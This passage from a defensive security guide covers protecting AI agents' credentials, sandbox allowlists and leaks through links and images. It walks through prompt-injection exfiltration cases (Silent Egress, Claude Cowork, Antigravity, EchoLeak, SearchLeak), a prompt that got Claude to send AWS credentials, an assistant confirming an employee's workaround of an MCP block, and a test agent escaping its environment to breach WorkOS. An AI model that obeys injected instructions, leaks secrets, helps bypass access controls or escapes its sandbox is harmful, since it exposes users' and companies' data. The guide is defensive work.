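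In *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, Hartman (2026) proposes that a service outside the agent keep the long-lived credential and use it to give the agent a token that expires by itself within seconds or minutes. GitHub and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds can already issue such tokens. The company needs a reliable way to identify each agent, and it has to keep the issuing service running at all times because agents stop working when they can't get a new token.

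If a thief steals a token at a random moment during its 15-minute lifetime, they can use it for 7.5 minutes on average, compared with 45 days for a key that the company replaces every 90 days.

Short token lifetimes work very well against leaks through old logs, but less well against automated theft. If a 15-minute token is stolen at a random moment, a thief who needs five minutes to use it, about as long as the whole attack that Microsoft described, has enough time in two cases out of three. An attacker who still controls the agent can also take the next token.

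Binding a token to its sender makes a stolen copy useless on its own. With DPoP, a standard method for this, the agent generates a pair of cryptographic keys and the issuer ties the token to the public key. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the service refuses a token that arrives without a matching signature. The private key may be in the same memory as the token, however, so a thief could steal both. The larger problem is that DPoP works only if the service checks the signature. According to Posta, services make no such check for GitHub's personal access tokens, ordinary API keys or the overwhelming majority of OAuth tokens for online business software.

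A credential broker is the strongest choice because the agent never receives a credential, even a temporary one. It is also the hardest to run. Hartman points out that every call takes an extra network hop, that the broker has to understand the format of each service it handles, and that all the agents stop if the broker fails.

Hartman nevertheless recommends short-lived tokens as the main method and would use the proxy mostly for services that can't check a signature. Posta thinks most enterprises should rely mainly on the proxy, because so few services check signatures and because a short-lived token is still a reusable secret in a system that shouldn't be trusted with one. He works on a commercial gateway of this kind, but his argument fits the support agent well, because the agent can't get a short-lived token if the ticketing system issues only permanent keys. A company whose agents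 work mostly inside one large cloud has better reason to follow Hartman.

Neither design is a standard. Hartman's proposal, which has an expiry date of 30 September 2026, is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. A newer draft by Sweeney, which expires in January 2027, proposes wrapping OAuth tokens so that agents can't see them.

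### One brokered request

Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a broker for agents that run in Docker's sandboxes. Suppose the support agent's code runs in one of these and needs to update a ticket. With Docker's "custom secrets", an experimental feature, the request goes like this:

1. **Placeholder.** Before the agent starts, an engineer stores the real key on the host, the machine that runs the sandbox. The engineer also specifies which domain may receive the key and which request header (a labelled line at the top of a web request) may carry it. Inside the sandbox, the usual environment variable contains a random placeholder.
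2. **Proxy.** The agent's code writes the ticket update, puts the placeholder where the key would normally go, and sends the request. A proxy on the host intercepts it.
3. **Policy check.** The proxy checks that network policy allows the destination. It then checks whether the domain and header match the ones the engineer approved for this secret. If they don't, the placeholder stays as it is.
4. **Substitution.** The proxy looks up the real key on the host and writes it into the header. It leaves the body of the request alone, which matters because otherwise an attacker could have the agent write the placeholder into a ticket and read the real key there afterwards.
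5. **Forwarding.** The proxy sends the request over an encrypted connection to the ticketing system, which receives an ordinary request with a valid key.
6. **Response.** The proxy searches the reply for the key, masks any copies it recognises, and returns the rest to the sandbox.

An agent that prints all its environment variables, like the coding assistant in NordLayer's case, would expose only the placeholder.

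Docker can also fetch the real key from a password manager or a cloud vault when the proxy needs it. For the services it supports directly, it keeps the key for 55 minutes by default. If an engineer revokes a leaked key and puts a new one in the vault, the proxy may keep sending the old one until that period ends, and every request will fail. Engineers can shorten the period or have the proxy fetch the key each time, but either change means more calls to the vault.

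The policy check in this example covers only the request's destination. A broker that can interpret the service's requests can also check what they do. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a proxy for Git in the web version of Claude Code. The sandbox has a limited credential that works only with the proxy. When the agent pushes code, the proxy verifies that credential and checks the push itself, for example that it goes to the configured branch, before attaching the real GitHub token. The support agent's broker could similarly block updates to any ticket except the current one.

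In Hartman's design, the agent submits a reason with each request, but the component that approves requests must ignore it, because an attacker who controls the agent can make it write a convincing reason. The reason goes into the log for investigators.

Substituting a header works only for web requests, and database programs usually log in with their own protocols. The simplest way to protect the support agent's database password is to keep it in a small service outside the sandbox that runs a few fixed queries. For Git over SSH, a protocol for secure remote logins, Docker forwards signature requests to the host, so programs in the sandbox can request a signature but can't read or copy the private key.

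### Why the proxy has to decrypt the traffic

Web requests normally travel over TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS. A proxy that only relays a TLS connection can't read the headers, so it can't replace the placeholder with the real credential. Anthropic's guide to deploying its agents securely explains that the proxy has to terminate the connection, which means decrypting the request, changing it, and encrypting it again for the destination.

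TLS is designed to stop one server from impersonating another, so the company has to configure the sandbox to accept the proxy in place of the ticketing system. Programs recognise a website by its certificate, which a trusted certificate authority has signed. The company creates its own authority, adds it to the sandbox's list of trusted ones, and uses it to sign a certificate for the proxy in the ticketing system's name. Anyone who steals the authority's private key can impersonate any website to that sandbox, so the key should stay outside it. Employees' laptops don't need to trust this authority.

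The company also has to trust whoever runs the proxy with everything that passes through it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) examines gateways that relay requests to model providers. While a gateway handles a request, it holds the prompts, responses, and tool inputs and outputs in readable form. The agent can't tell whether the provider's response was changed or replaced at the gateway, so if someone alters a tool call on the way back, the agent executes the altered version. A proxy run by an outside company therefore belongs in the exit register as a supplier.

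Anthropic's guide describes giving the agent a custom tool, which avoids interception. The agent calls the tool to update the ticket, and a service outside the sandbox makes the authenticated request. Someone has to write and maintain a tool for each service, but a tool that can only update a ticket is much easier to check than arbitrary web traffic. This is probably the better option for the support agent, which uses a handful of services. The decrypting proxy is a better fit for a coding agent that needs dozens of package sites and APIs.

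A proxy also gives no protection if programs can bypass it. Some software ignores the usual proxy settings. For example, the built-in web-request function in Node.js, a JavaScript platform, ignores them unless a developer changes the default. The network has to block direct connections or redirect them to the proxy, because a compromised agent can't be trusted to use it.

### Delegated access and the MCP rules

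A single key for the ticketing system gives every user of the agent the same permissions. Delegated access instead ties the agent's permissions to a particular person. The usual standard for this is OAuth, which lets someone authorize an application to act on their account without giving it their password.

Suppose a support worker connects the agent to the ticketing system through an MCP server. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the server refuses the first request and points the client (the program connecting on the agent's behalf) to an authorization server. The client opens the authorization server's login page in the worker's browser, where the worker logs in and approves certain permissions, called scopes. The authorization server returns a one-time code, which the client exchanges for an access token. The client must also prove that it started the process, so a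 thief who intercepts the code can't redeem it.

The client must name the MCP server it wants the token for, and that server must reject tokens meant for any other service. The server must also not pass the client's token on. To call the ticketing system's API, it needs a separate token from that system's authorization server, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026).

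Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives the reasons for this rule. If services accept each other's tokens, an attacker who breaks into one can use its tokens to access the others. The ticketing system might also treat a token as already checked when the MCP server had only forwarded it. The ticketing system's logs could also show the wrong caller for the request, which would make a theft much harder to investigate.

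The July 2026 revision tightened other checks. An attacker who controls one authorization server might trick a client into sending it a code issued by an honest one. To prevent this, clients must now check that any issuer named in a response is the one they expected. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), clients also can't reuse credentials from one authorization server to identify themselves to another. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, observes that none of this is new to OAuth. Companies can therefore apply the identity systems and skills they already have.

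The rules have two large gaps. Authorization is optional in MCP, and local servers (those on the same machine as the client) should take their credentials from the environment instead. A developer can therefore follow the standard and still use the weakest of the four choices.

Long tasks create another weakness. Authorization servers should issue short-lived access tokens, but an agent may work for hours after the user has left. The client can then use a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it exchanges for new access tokens. The client must keep the refresh token confidential, because the short lifetime of an access token doesn't limit a thief who has both.

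A broker can store these tokens for the user. In the gateway that Posta describes, the agent's first call to GitHub fails and returns a link. The user opens the link and consents in their own browser, and the gateway saves the tokens under that user's name. The gateway then attaches the right token to later calls, so the agent never sees it. A newer scheme lets a company's identity system approve access without asking each user, but few services support it yet, and the gateway still has to store the resulting tokens.

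### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025, thieves exploited such a store of credentials, held by Drift, a chat agent for company websites made by the sales-software firm Salesloft. Companies that used Drift connected it through OAuth to their Salesforce accounts, where they keep customer records, and Drift held the resulting tokens.

Salesloft said the attackers had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Salesloft*). They then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took customers' tokens. Google's report on the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), says that the attackers exported large volumes of data from Salesforce between 8 and 18 August and searched it for more credentials, such as Amazon keys and passwords. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it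 knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations.

The stolen tokens were valid and Salesforce accepted them, so the attackers didn't have to break into Salesforce or fool the chat agent. Shorter token lifetimes alone would have done little, because the attackers also had refresh tokens. Sender binding would have helped only if Drift had kept the private keys somewhere the attackers couldn't reach.

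Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect Drift and Salesforce but didn't mention that anyone had stolen tokens. A customer who read it as routine maintenance had no reason to check logs or replace the passwords stored in its support cases. Google at first thought the damage was limited to Salesforce. On 28 August it confirmed that the attackers had also used Drift's tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and it advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

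A customer's own broker wouldn't have prevented this, because the supplier held the tokens. Customers could still have limited the loss by giving the tokens narrower scopes. The attackers queried support cases, accounts, users and sales opportunities, and a website chat agent probably doesn't need to export all of those. Customers could also have kept passwords out of support cases, where the attackers looked for them.

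### What an attacker can still do through a broker

An attacker who takes over the support agent can't steal a brokered key but can still use it. The proxy attaches the real key to any ticket update that passes the policy check, including a malicious one. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment that runs a small proxy beside each agent, so an attacker who compromises an agent gets access to the proxy's interface instead of the raw credentials. That proxy restricts the destinations, the number of requests and the amount of data in each, which slows data theft but doesn't prevent it.

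Tests of brokers support the limited claim that an agent can work without holding the key. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), an agent completed an authenticated call through a commercial vault by naming a connector, and unrelated destinations received no credential. The researchers ran both experiments in their own account on one vendor's product. They list excessive permissions and unapproved actions among the remaining risks.

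*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) tests a broker for agents that hand work to other agents. Each handover produces a short-lived token with the same permissions or fewer, tied to the agent that receives it. The broker, about 160 lines of Python, blocked four kinds of attack that succeeded without it, including token theft and a compromised sub-agent. This was a modest test, with only four scenarios, all chosen by the broker's designers. A hijacked agent can still do anything its own token permits, so limiting those permissions matters as much as using the broker.

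A service can also send the secret back, for example in an error message that repeats the request's headers, including the key the proxy inserted. Docker's proxy masks the key in its original form and in three common encodings. Docker warns that it can miss other forms, such as a key split across two fields. The proxy also doesn't inspect WebSocket messages, which many applications use for live updates, and it masks only custom secrets. Engineers should test each service by sending it a deliberately faulty request with a worthless key and checking what comes back.

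The most serious weakness is that the broker gathers many keys in one place. A break-in at the broker is the only threat Hartman rates as critical in his design. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* suggests that attackers know about this weakness. Wiz, a cloud security vendor, set up honeypots, which are decoy servers that record attacks. Some ran LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that holds keys for many model providers and can attach them to requests.

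Attackers exploited a flaw in how LiteLLM checked callers of its MCP gateway. When the check failed, the software treated the caller as a user with no restrictions instead of refusing the request. In other sessions, attackers who already had access took the gateway's master key from the running program's memory. The key wasn't in any file on disk, so scanning the disk for secrets would not have found it. Honeypots can't show how often attackers compromise real gateways, but these attackers clearly knew how LiteLLM works internally.

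Wiz advises operators to require authentication and restrict the gateway's permissions and outgoing connections. It also advises them to patch quickly, because attackers often use a fix to develop an exploit as soon as the fix appears in public code. Patching doesn't help when the update is malicious, as in March 2026, when attackers put a credential stealer into LiteLLM's published packages. Hartman cites this attack as a reason for his design.

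He proposes splitting the broker in two. One part approves requests but can't reach the credentials, while the other handles the credentials and accepts only signed approvals. Posta's company encrypts the stored tokens and has a separate service authorise each decryption, so a thief who copies the database can't read the tokens. For a small company, giving each team its own broker may be more realistic, since a break-in at one exposes only that team's keys.

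### Going around the approved connection

Employees can also undo a broker's protection without meaning harm. TechRadar describes a second case from NordLayer, in which an employee wanted an AI assistant to fetch information from Confluence, the company's internal documentation site. When the company's MCP connection appeared to block those pages, the employee asked whether a new API token would get around the block, and the assistant confirmed that it worked.

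The restriction covered the MCP connection but not Confluence itself, possibly because the two have different access rules. According to *Confluence MCP vs Confluence API for AI Agents (2026)* by Scalekit, which sells tools for connecting agents to such services, an administrator has to enable API tokens before anyone can use them with the official MCP server from Atlassian, Confluence's maker. Confluence's ordinary API accepts them without that step. If the company's settings worked this way, the employee could replace a connection that administrators controlled with a key that administrators might not know about.

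The employee suggested the token, so the gap would have remained even if the agent had remembered the company's rules, which NordLayer's expert blames agents for not doing. The company has to apply the same restriction in Confluence by limiting who can create tokens and what those tokens can read. Hartman also recommends searching each service's logs for calls that didn't come through the broker, which would reveal a token like this one. TechRadar adds that companies should provide approved ways to get the information people need. If the employee had a good reason to read those pages, a quick way to request access would have removed most of the temptation to create the token.

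## Restricting where an agent's code can connect

Keeping a key out of the sandbox doesn't protect the data that is in it. The support agent's sandbox contains the customer's invoice file. If code there can connect to any address, an attacker who controls the agent can send the file to their own server. The company should therefore block all connections by default and allow only the few that the job needs.

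### Refusal by default

Claude Code has an optional sandbox for the shell commands it runs, and Anthropic documents the design in enough detail for other teams to copy it. On Linux, each command runs in a separate network namespace, a private set of network connections with no link to the real network. Commands can reach the real network only through a proxy that runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the hostname (the site's name) in each request against an allowlist, which starts empty.

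Programs find the proxy through environment variables. A program that ignores those variables can't connect at all, which is the safe way to fail. But most database drivers ignore them, so they fail even when their destination is on the allowlist. An engineer can exempt such a program from the sandbox, but it then has the user's full access to files and the network. The support agent avoids this problem if a small service outside the sandbox runs its database queries.

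The company also has to control name lookups, because they can carry data out of the sandbox. Before connecting to a site, a program normally sends the hostname to a name server, which returns a numeric address. If an attacker owns a domain and runs its name server, code in the sandbox can look up a hostname that consists of a customer's name followed by that domain. The attacker then receives the customer's name even if the code never connects to the site. The sandbox should therefore have no access to a name server. The proxy should do the lookups instead, and only for hostnames on the allowlist.

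The proxy also has to check the address a hostname resolves to, because a domain's owner decides where it points. Many cloud machines can reach a metadata service, a local address that returns the machine's credentials to programs that request them. Claude Code's proxy refuses to connect if a permitted hostname resolves only to local addresses such as this one. Versions before 2.1.284 connected to whatever address the lookup returned. The check doesn't apply when a program requests a numeric address directly, or when the traffic continues through a company's own proxy, which does the lookup itself.

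Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried to make Perplexity's servers fetch credentials from cloud metadata services. It used chains of redirects and domains whose addresses change between the check and the connection. At its peak, the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. Perplexity says its checks on outgoing addresses and its authorisation checks blocked every probe. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that ordinary controls can withstand a very persistent agent.

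Perplexity's agent platform flagged the probing in its application logs. A sandbox proxy should likewise log every refusal, with the time, the program and the destination. The support agent has few reasons to try an unlisted address, so refusals should be rare enough for someone to investigate each one. At another company, the same attacker's agent installed a program that called back about 1,000 times in 15 hours. Refusing outgoing connections by default would probably have stopped those calls, and the log would have shown that something was wrong.

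Some of Claude Code's defaults are too permissive for an agent that works unattended. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. When the sandbox blocks a command, the model may also ask to run it again outside the sandbox. Administrators can turn off both behaviours and have the proxy refuse unlisted hosts instead of prompting someone for approval.

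### Files and network together

Anthropic's sandbox has one boundary for files and another for the network, and Anthropic argues that both are necessary. Without the network boundary, a hijacked agent can read a private login key and send it to an attacker. Without the file boundary, the agent can get its network access back, for example by adding a command to a file that the developer's terminal runs on startup. The next time the developer opens a terminal, the command runs outside the sandbox. Claude Code therefore stops sandboxed commands from changing startup files in the project folder, its own settings and the scripts that Git runs automatically.

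The default rules for reading files are looser. Sandboxed commands can read most of the computer, including credential files, until someone lists the files to protect. If nobody does, only the network boundary prevents an attacker from getting those credentials.

The sandbox also covers only shell commands. Claude Code's tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. Limiting the sandbox to three domains therefore doesn't limit the page-fetching tool. Antigravity had the opposite gap, with a rule that covered its file-reading tools but not the command line. For the support agent, the company should run the whole harness in a container or virtual machine and put a tighter sandbox around the code inside it.

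These boundaries have to be in place before the agent reads anything. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three flaws that allowed code to run before the user had agreed to trust a project folder. In the simplest case, Claude Code ran a command from the folder's settings file on startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by having Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing those settings.

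Isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. The security software that companies often install to monitor employees' computers can't see inside the virtual machine that Claude Cowork uses. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A company with the same problem can at least watch the proxy's log in real time.

### Leaks that don't appear in the answer

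A company might try to catch leaks by checking the agent's answers. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that automatically fetched a web page when the user asked for a summary of it. The agent used qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, and its prompt contained a fake secret. The page contained instructions to send the secret to the researchers' server, whose log showed whether the attack had worked.

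The researchers put the instructions in four different parts of the page, delivered the page directly or through redirects, and asked for the secret either whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, or 480 runs in total. The agent contacted the server in 423 of these runs (88%) and in none of the 120 runs with harmless pages.

In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer the user saw was harmless. A perfect check on answers would therefore have caught only about 21 of the 423 attacks, and too late, because the agent had already sent the request.

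The researchers then compared defences on one simple version of the attack, with 30 runs for each. Without any defence, the attack always worked. An instruction never to obey web content reduced its success rate to 67%, while marking the page's text as untrusted made no difference. With a domain allowlist, the agent still tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, but the allowlist blocked every attempt. This result was nearly guaranteed because the researchers had chosen an attacker domain that was clearly outside the list, but it shows that the block works even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

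Lan and colleagues' results for content filters are harder to trust. A filter that blocked random-looking text let no leaks through, but the agent also attempted none while it was on. The filter acts only after the model has written its request, so it shouldn't have changed what the model tried to do. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids such text when monitoring is active, but they don't explain how it could detect the monitoring. Their figures for secrets sent in pieces also contain an error. They report 26% for leaks in the first request but only 16% for leaks within the first three, which by their definition include leaks in the first.

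The 88% isn't a good estimate for current products, because the model was small and the secret was in its prompt. Anthropic reports that attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model in one prompt-injection benchmark succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts and in 5–6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts. The finding about harmless answers probably applies more widely, since any agent that can make web requests can leak data without mentioning it to the user.

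### A plausible request from a colleague

A model's resistance to prompt injection doesn't help much when the user supplies the malicious instructions. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic got an employee to run a prompt in Claude Code by sending what looked like an ordinary request. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts.

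These were repeats of a single prompt, so the result shows how reliable that prompt was, not how often such attacks succeed in general. (After the researchers shared it on the company's Slack, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. They added a canary to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked the prompt up.)

Anthropic concludes that only controls on the agent's environment would have stopped the theft. Its model-level defences rely on what the user wants, and here the user appeared to want what the prompt described. Asking the employee to approve the action would probably have failed too, because the employee already trusted the request. A proxy that blocked the outside address would have prevented the theft, and a file rule that hid the credentials would have prevented it one step earlier.

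Claude Code's users approve about 93% of permission prompts. Most of these requests are presumably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, but Anthropic says that people pay less attention as the prompts pile up. It found that sandboxing reduced prompts by 84%. Approvals make more sense for the few decisions that remain, such as whether to add a new destination to the allowlist. Someone other than the user who wants the task finished should make those decisions.

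### An allowlist for the support agent

A network block is only useful if attackers can't receive data at any permitted address, so the company should check each entry on its allowlist for this risk. The support agent's list might look like this:

| Connection | Reason for it | Could a stranger receive data there? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox to the company's package store | Scripts need code libraries to read invoice files | Yes, if the store accepts uploads or forwards requests to public sites | Read-only; staff choose the packages in advance |
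| Ticket tool to the ticketing system | The agent updates the ticket | Yes; anyone can open an account with the same supplier, and customers can read public replies | Company's own account and key; internal notes on the current ticket only |
| Harness to the customer-query service | The agent needs the customer's record | No; only company systems can reach it | Fixed queries; current customer only |
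| Harness to the model provider | The model runs there | Yes; anyone can open an account | Company's own key; text generation only, with no file uploads |
| Harness to the mail service | The agent replies to the customer | Yes; anyone can have an email address | Delivery only to the address on the account |
| Page fetcher to the public web | The agent needs the bank's description of its format | Yes; anyone can run a website | Separate environment with no customer data |
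| Harness and proxy to the log collector | Staff need a record of activity and refusals | No, if the collector is internal | Permission to add records but not read them |

Most of the answers are yes, but many depend on the conditions in the last column. An allowlist entry should name a port as well as a hostname, because in Claude Code an entry without a port permits every port on that host. Wildcards that cover all of a domain's subdomains are risky on hosting services, where an attacker may be able to register a subdomain.

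The list also separates programs with different needs. The harness has to reach the model provider, but the invoice script in the sandbox doesn't, so the sandbox can't connect there. The sandbox's only permitted destination is the site it downloads code libraries from, and the company can remove that entry too if it installs the libraries when it builds the sandbox.

Even an internal package store can leak data, because some stores fetch missing packages from public sites and pass on whatever package name the code asks for. In its discussion of an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the security vendor Rapid7 counts package mirrors and similar systems between an agent and the internet as part of the security boundary. These systems need the same care as the sandbox's proxy.

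### Permitted addresses that accept anyone's data

The line for the model provider needs such strict conditions because Claude Cowork's allowlist let an attacker collect files through Anthropic's own API. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after the product's release, describes the underlying flaw as known but unresolved. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude read other files in the folder and used that key to upload them. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only that the request was going to Anthropic, which Cowork has to contact to work.

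Anthropic fixed this with another proxy, inside Cowork's virtual machine, that intercepts traffic to the API. It accepts only requests with that machine's session token, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch other addresses. Anthropic put the proxy inside the machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. A company that runs a separate proxy for each sandbox can do the same check outside the sandbox, where a hijacked agent is less able to tamper with it.

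Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning it permits everything a program can do at that address. Anthropic also observes that the standard isolation software held up while its custom proxy failed. A company that writes its own proxy should expect mistakes in it.

PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* reports that the default allowlist for Antigravity's browser included a public request-logging site. Anyone can create an address there and read the requests sent to it, so the attacker didn't need to find a loophole in a trusted service. In PromptArmor's test with the poisoned web page (described in Willison, 2025), the model sent out the stolen credentials and code by opening a malicious address in the browser. Developers use request-logging sites to test software, which may be why this one was on the list. Buyers should read a product's default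 allowlist before relying on it and delete any entry that nobody can justify.

Large shared sites are harder to remove. A coding agent may need GitHub, but anyone can create a GitHub account and receive data there. Anthropic warns that permitting such a broad domain can allow data theft. Lan and colleagues add that an attacker could take over a legitimate site or use one that redirects visitors elsewhere. The proxy should therefore recheck the destination after every redirect.

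### What a domain filter can't see

A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can check the hostname but not which account a request uses, which page it asks for, or whether it uploads a file. The code also supplies the hostname and can give a false one. In domain fronting, the code asks the proxy for a permitted site but names a different one inside the encrypted request. If both sites use the same hosting network, that network may deliver the request to the second site. Anthropic acknowledges that code in its sandbox may be able to do this.

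A proxy that decrypts the traffic can compare the two hostnames and apply the conditions in the support agent's allowlist, such as accepting only the company's own key or refusing file uploads. In the Cowork case, that kind of check was needed to tell the theft from a normal request.

Decrypting traffic doesn't automatically provide these checks. Claude Code has an experimental setting that decrypts traffic so that its proxy can insert credentials, but the setting doesn't add content filtering. A company can use its own proxy instead, but Claude Code then stops applying its allowlist and its check for local addresses to that traffic, so the company has to rebuild both. Claude Code also uses two proxy ports. If the company replaces only one, a command can still go through the other, where different rules apply.

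The company also has to guard a proxy that can read all the traffic, and some programs reject its certificate. Engineers may respond by exempting those programs from the sandbox, which would be worse than leaving their traffic encrypted. Encoded or disguised data may still get past a filter that can read the traffic.

For the support agent, decrypting traffic is worthwhile for the ticketing system and the model provider, where the company shares a hostname with other customers. It adds less for internal services that already accept only a few fixed requests. The mail service needs a check on the recipient, which is easier to do in the program that sends the email.

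### A test agent that reached a real company

Outbound restrictions also protect other people from an agent. In autumn 2026, a security researcher was running benchmark tests with ARTEX, the security-testing framework. The agent escaped its isolated test environment and broke into an internal tool at WorkOS, which sells login software to developers. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the agent first got into the tool on 25 October and copied records in bulk on 30 October. The records included customers' contact details and excerpts from sales calls and support conversations.

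WorkOS found four gaps in its own defenses. The tool's API was reachable from the internet and accepted a predictable credential that developers had meant only for local testing. Nothing limited how quickly records could be retrieved, and monitoring failed to catch the activity in time. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system on 30 October, after the bulk copying had ended. WorkOS removed public access to the tool, secured its login and replaced the credentials for connected services. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that WorkOS also blocked internet access to all its internally developed tools and began using ARTEX to test its own systems.

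WorkOS doesn't explain how the agent got out of the test environment, so the exact failure on the researcher's side is unclear. But the environment failed to keep the agent away from a company that had nothing to do with the test. The researcher contacted WorkOS only after the company had published its first notice on 2 November, more than a week after the first access. If nobody on the researcher's side had noticed the access before then, the test environment also lacked useful alerts.

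The researcher confirmed deleting the data, and an independent forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to WorkOS's logs. A criminal using the same tool would presumably have kept the data.

An agent built to attack computers needs a stricter boundary than the support agent. Its allowlist should contain only the practice targets, and it should have no general route to the internet. An attempt to contact anything else should stop the run and alert a person, because the agent can attack a real company in minutes and people may not read a log of refused connections until the next day. Before the run, the researcher should test the boundary by having the agent's own tools try to reach an outside server that the researcher controls. A test from an ordinary terminal proves little, because the terminal may be outside the sandbox.

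## Stopping leaks through links, images and previews

The sandbox's proxy controls network requests from the code an agent runs, but not from the browsers of people who read the agent's output. If the agent's note on a ticket contains an image, a support worker who opens the note has a browser that fetches the image from whatever address the model wrote, using an ordinary internet connection outside the proxy.

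### How a web address carries data

A web address can contain almost any text after the site's name, and the browser sends this text to the site when it requests the page. Websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out, so the site's owner can read the text later. To steal a customer's bank details this way, an attacker needs only a website and a model that will add the details to the end of one of the site's addresses.

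Unlike a link, an image can leak data without a click. Many AI products format their answers with Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images, in which an image is written as an address with a few symbols around it. The browser requests that address to show the image, so it sends any data in the address as soon as the answer appears. The image can be a single grey pixel, as in one test in PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*.

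Messaging apps cause the same problem with ordinary links. Slack and Telegram can show a preview with a linked page's title and perhaps a thumbnail, but they have to request the page to build it. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains that this request reaches the attacker's server whether or not the user clicks.

The right control depends on which computer makes the request.

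| What triggers the request | What makes the request | Where to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone clicks a link | That person's browser | Remove the link, or show its full destination |
| An answer contains an image | The reader's browser | Leave images out, sanitise the answer, restrict image sources |
| A message contains a link | Usually the messaging service's server | Turn off previews |
| The agent opens a page | The harness or the provider's fetching tool | Check the address first |
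| A permitted site fetches a second address | That site's server | Keep such sites off the list of permitted sources |

### Leaving remote images out

The simplest defence is to display no images from external servers. The harness removes them from the model's output and shows each link as plain text with its full destination, because a link's visible text may not match where it goes. This barely affects the support agent, since a note about an invoice export rarely needs a picture.

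A company that wants to show pictures, such as screenshots of its own product, can store them itself and have the model pick one by number. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) list another option, a media proxy that fetches an outside image only if its address carries a valid, time-limited signature. The model can't sign an address it makes up, but the protection is lost if the harness signs every address the model writes.

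Asking the user before loading an outside image is a weaker defense, because the user has to look at a long address and judge whether any part of it is private data. It is still better than loading the image silently. PromptArmor advised Notion, which makes workplace software, to stop loading outside images in AI-written pages without the user's explicit approval.

### Sanitising an answer before the browser loads it

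Products that display formatted answers need to sanitise them by removing or disabling anything that could trigger a request. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their email and files, had a filter for this when Aim Labs, a security vendor's research group, attacked it in January 2025. The group named the attack EchoLeak.

The attacker only had to send an employee an email. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering the employee's question, instructions in it got the model to put sensitive data into an image's address. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how each of Copilot's defences failed. A classifier meant to catch prompt injection missed the email because the instructions seemed to be for the employee and never mentioned AI. The sanitising filter removed outside links and images written in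 the usual Markdown form, but missed those that used a label in place of the address and gave the address on a separate line.

A filter that searches for text patterns will keep having this problem, because Markdown has many ways to write the same thing. It is safer to sanitise the answer after the display software has converted it into paragraphs, links and images. At that point every image is identified as an image, however the model wrote it, and the sanitiser can delete everything except a short list of permitted elements.

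Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the attack became public, and said no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips labelled links and embedded images from content that comes from outside. They used only published material, so they can't confirm how completely this fixes the vulnerability.

A correct sanitiser can also fail by running too late. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot's enterprise search that started with a link to a genuine Microsoft page. When an employee clicked the link, Copilot carried out the search query in it as an instruction, looked up an email and wrote the email's title into the address of an image.

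Copilot tried to disable such images by wrapping the answer in a code block, which makes a browser show the image's code as text. But it added the wrapping only after the model had finished writing. Copilot displays answers as the model generates them, so the browser had already requested the image. An email's title alone can be valuable to an attacker, since some services put a login code in the subject line.

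Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers too. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, Microsoft has no evidence that anyone used the flaw maliciously. Microsoft rated it critical on its own scale, but it scored only 6.5 out of 10 on the standard scale for software flaws because the attack needed a click.

Varonis, which sells data-security software, recommends sanitising output at the moment of display. To do this, the harness holds back any text that might be the start of an image or link until it has the whole thing, then decides whether to pass it on. Readers might notice a slight delay. A company can test this by having the model write an image link that points to a server the company controls, then checking that server's log for a request. Checking only the finished screen would have missed SearchLeak, because by then the image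 had turned into harmless text.

### Restricting image sources with a content security policy

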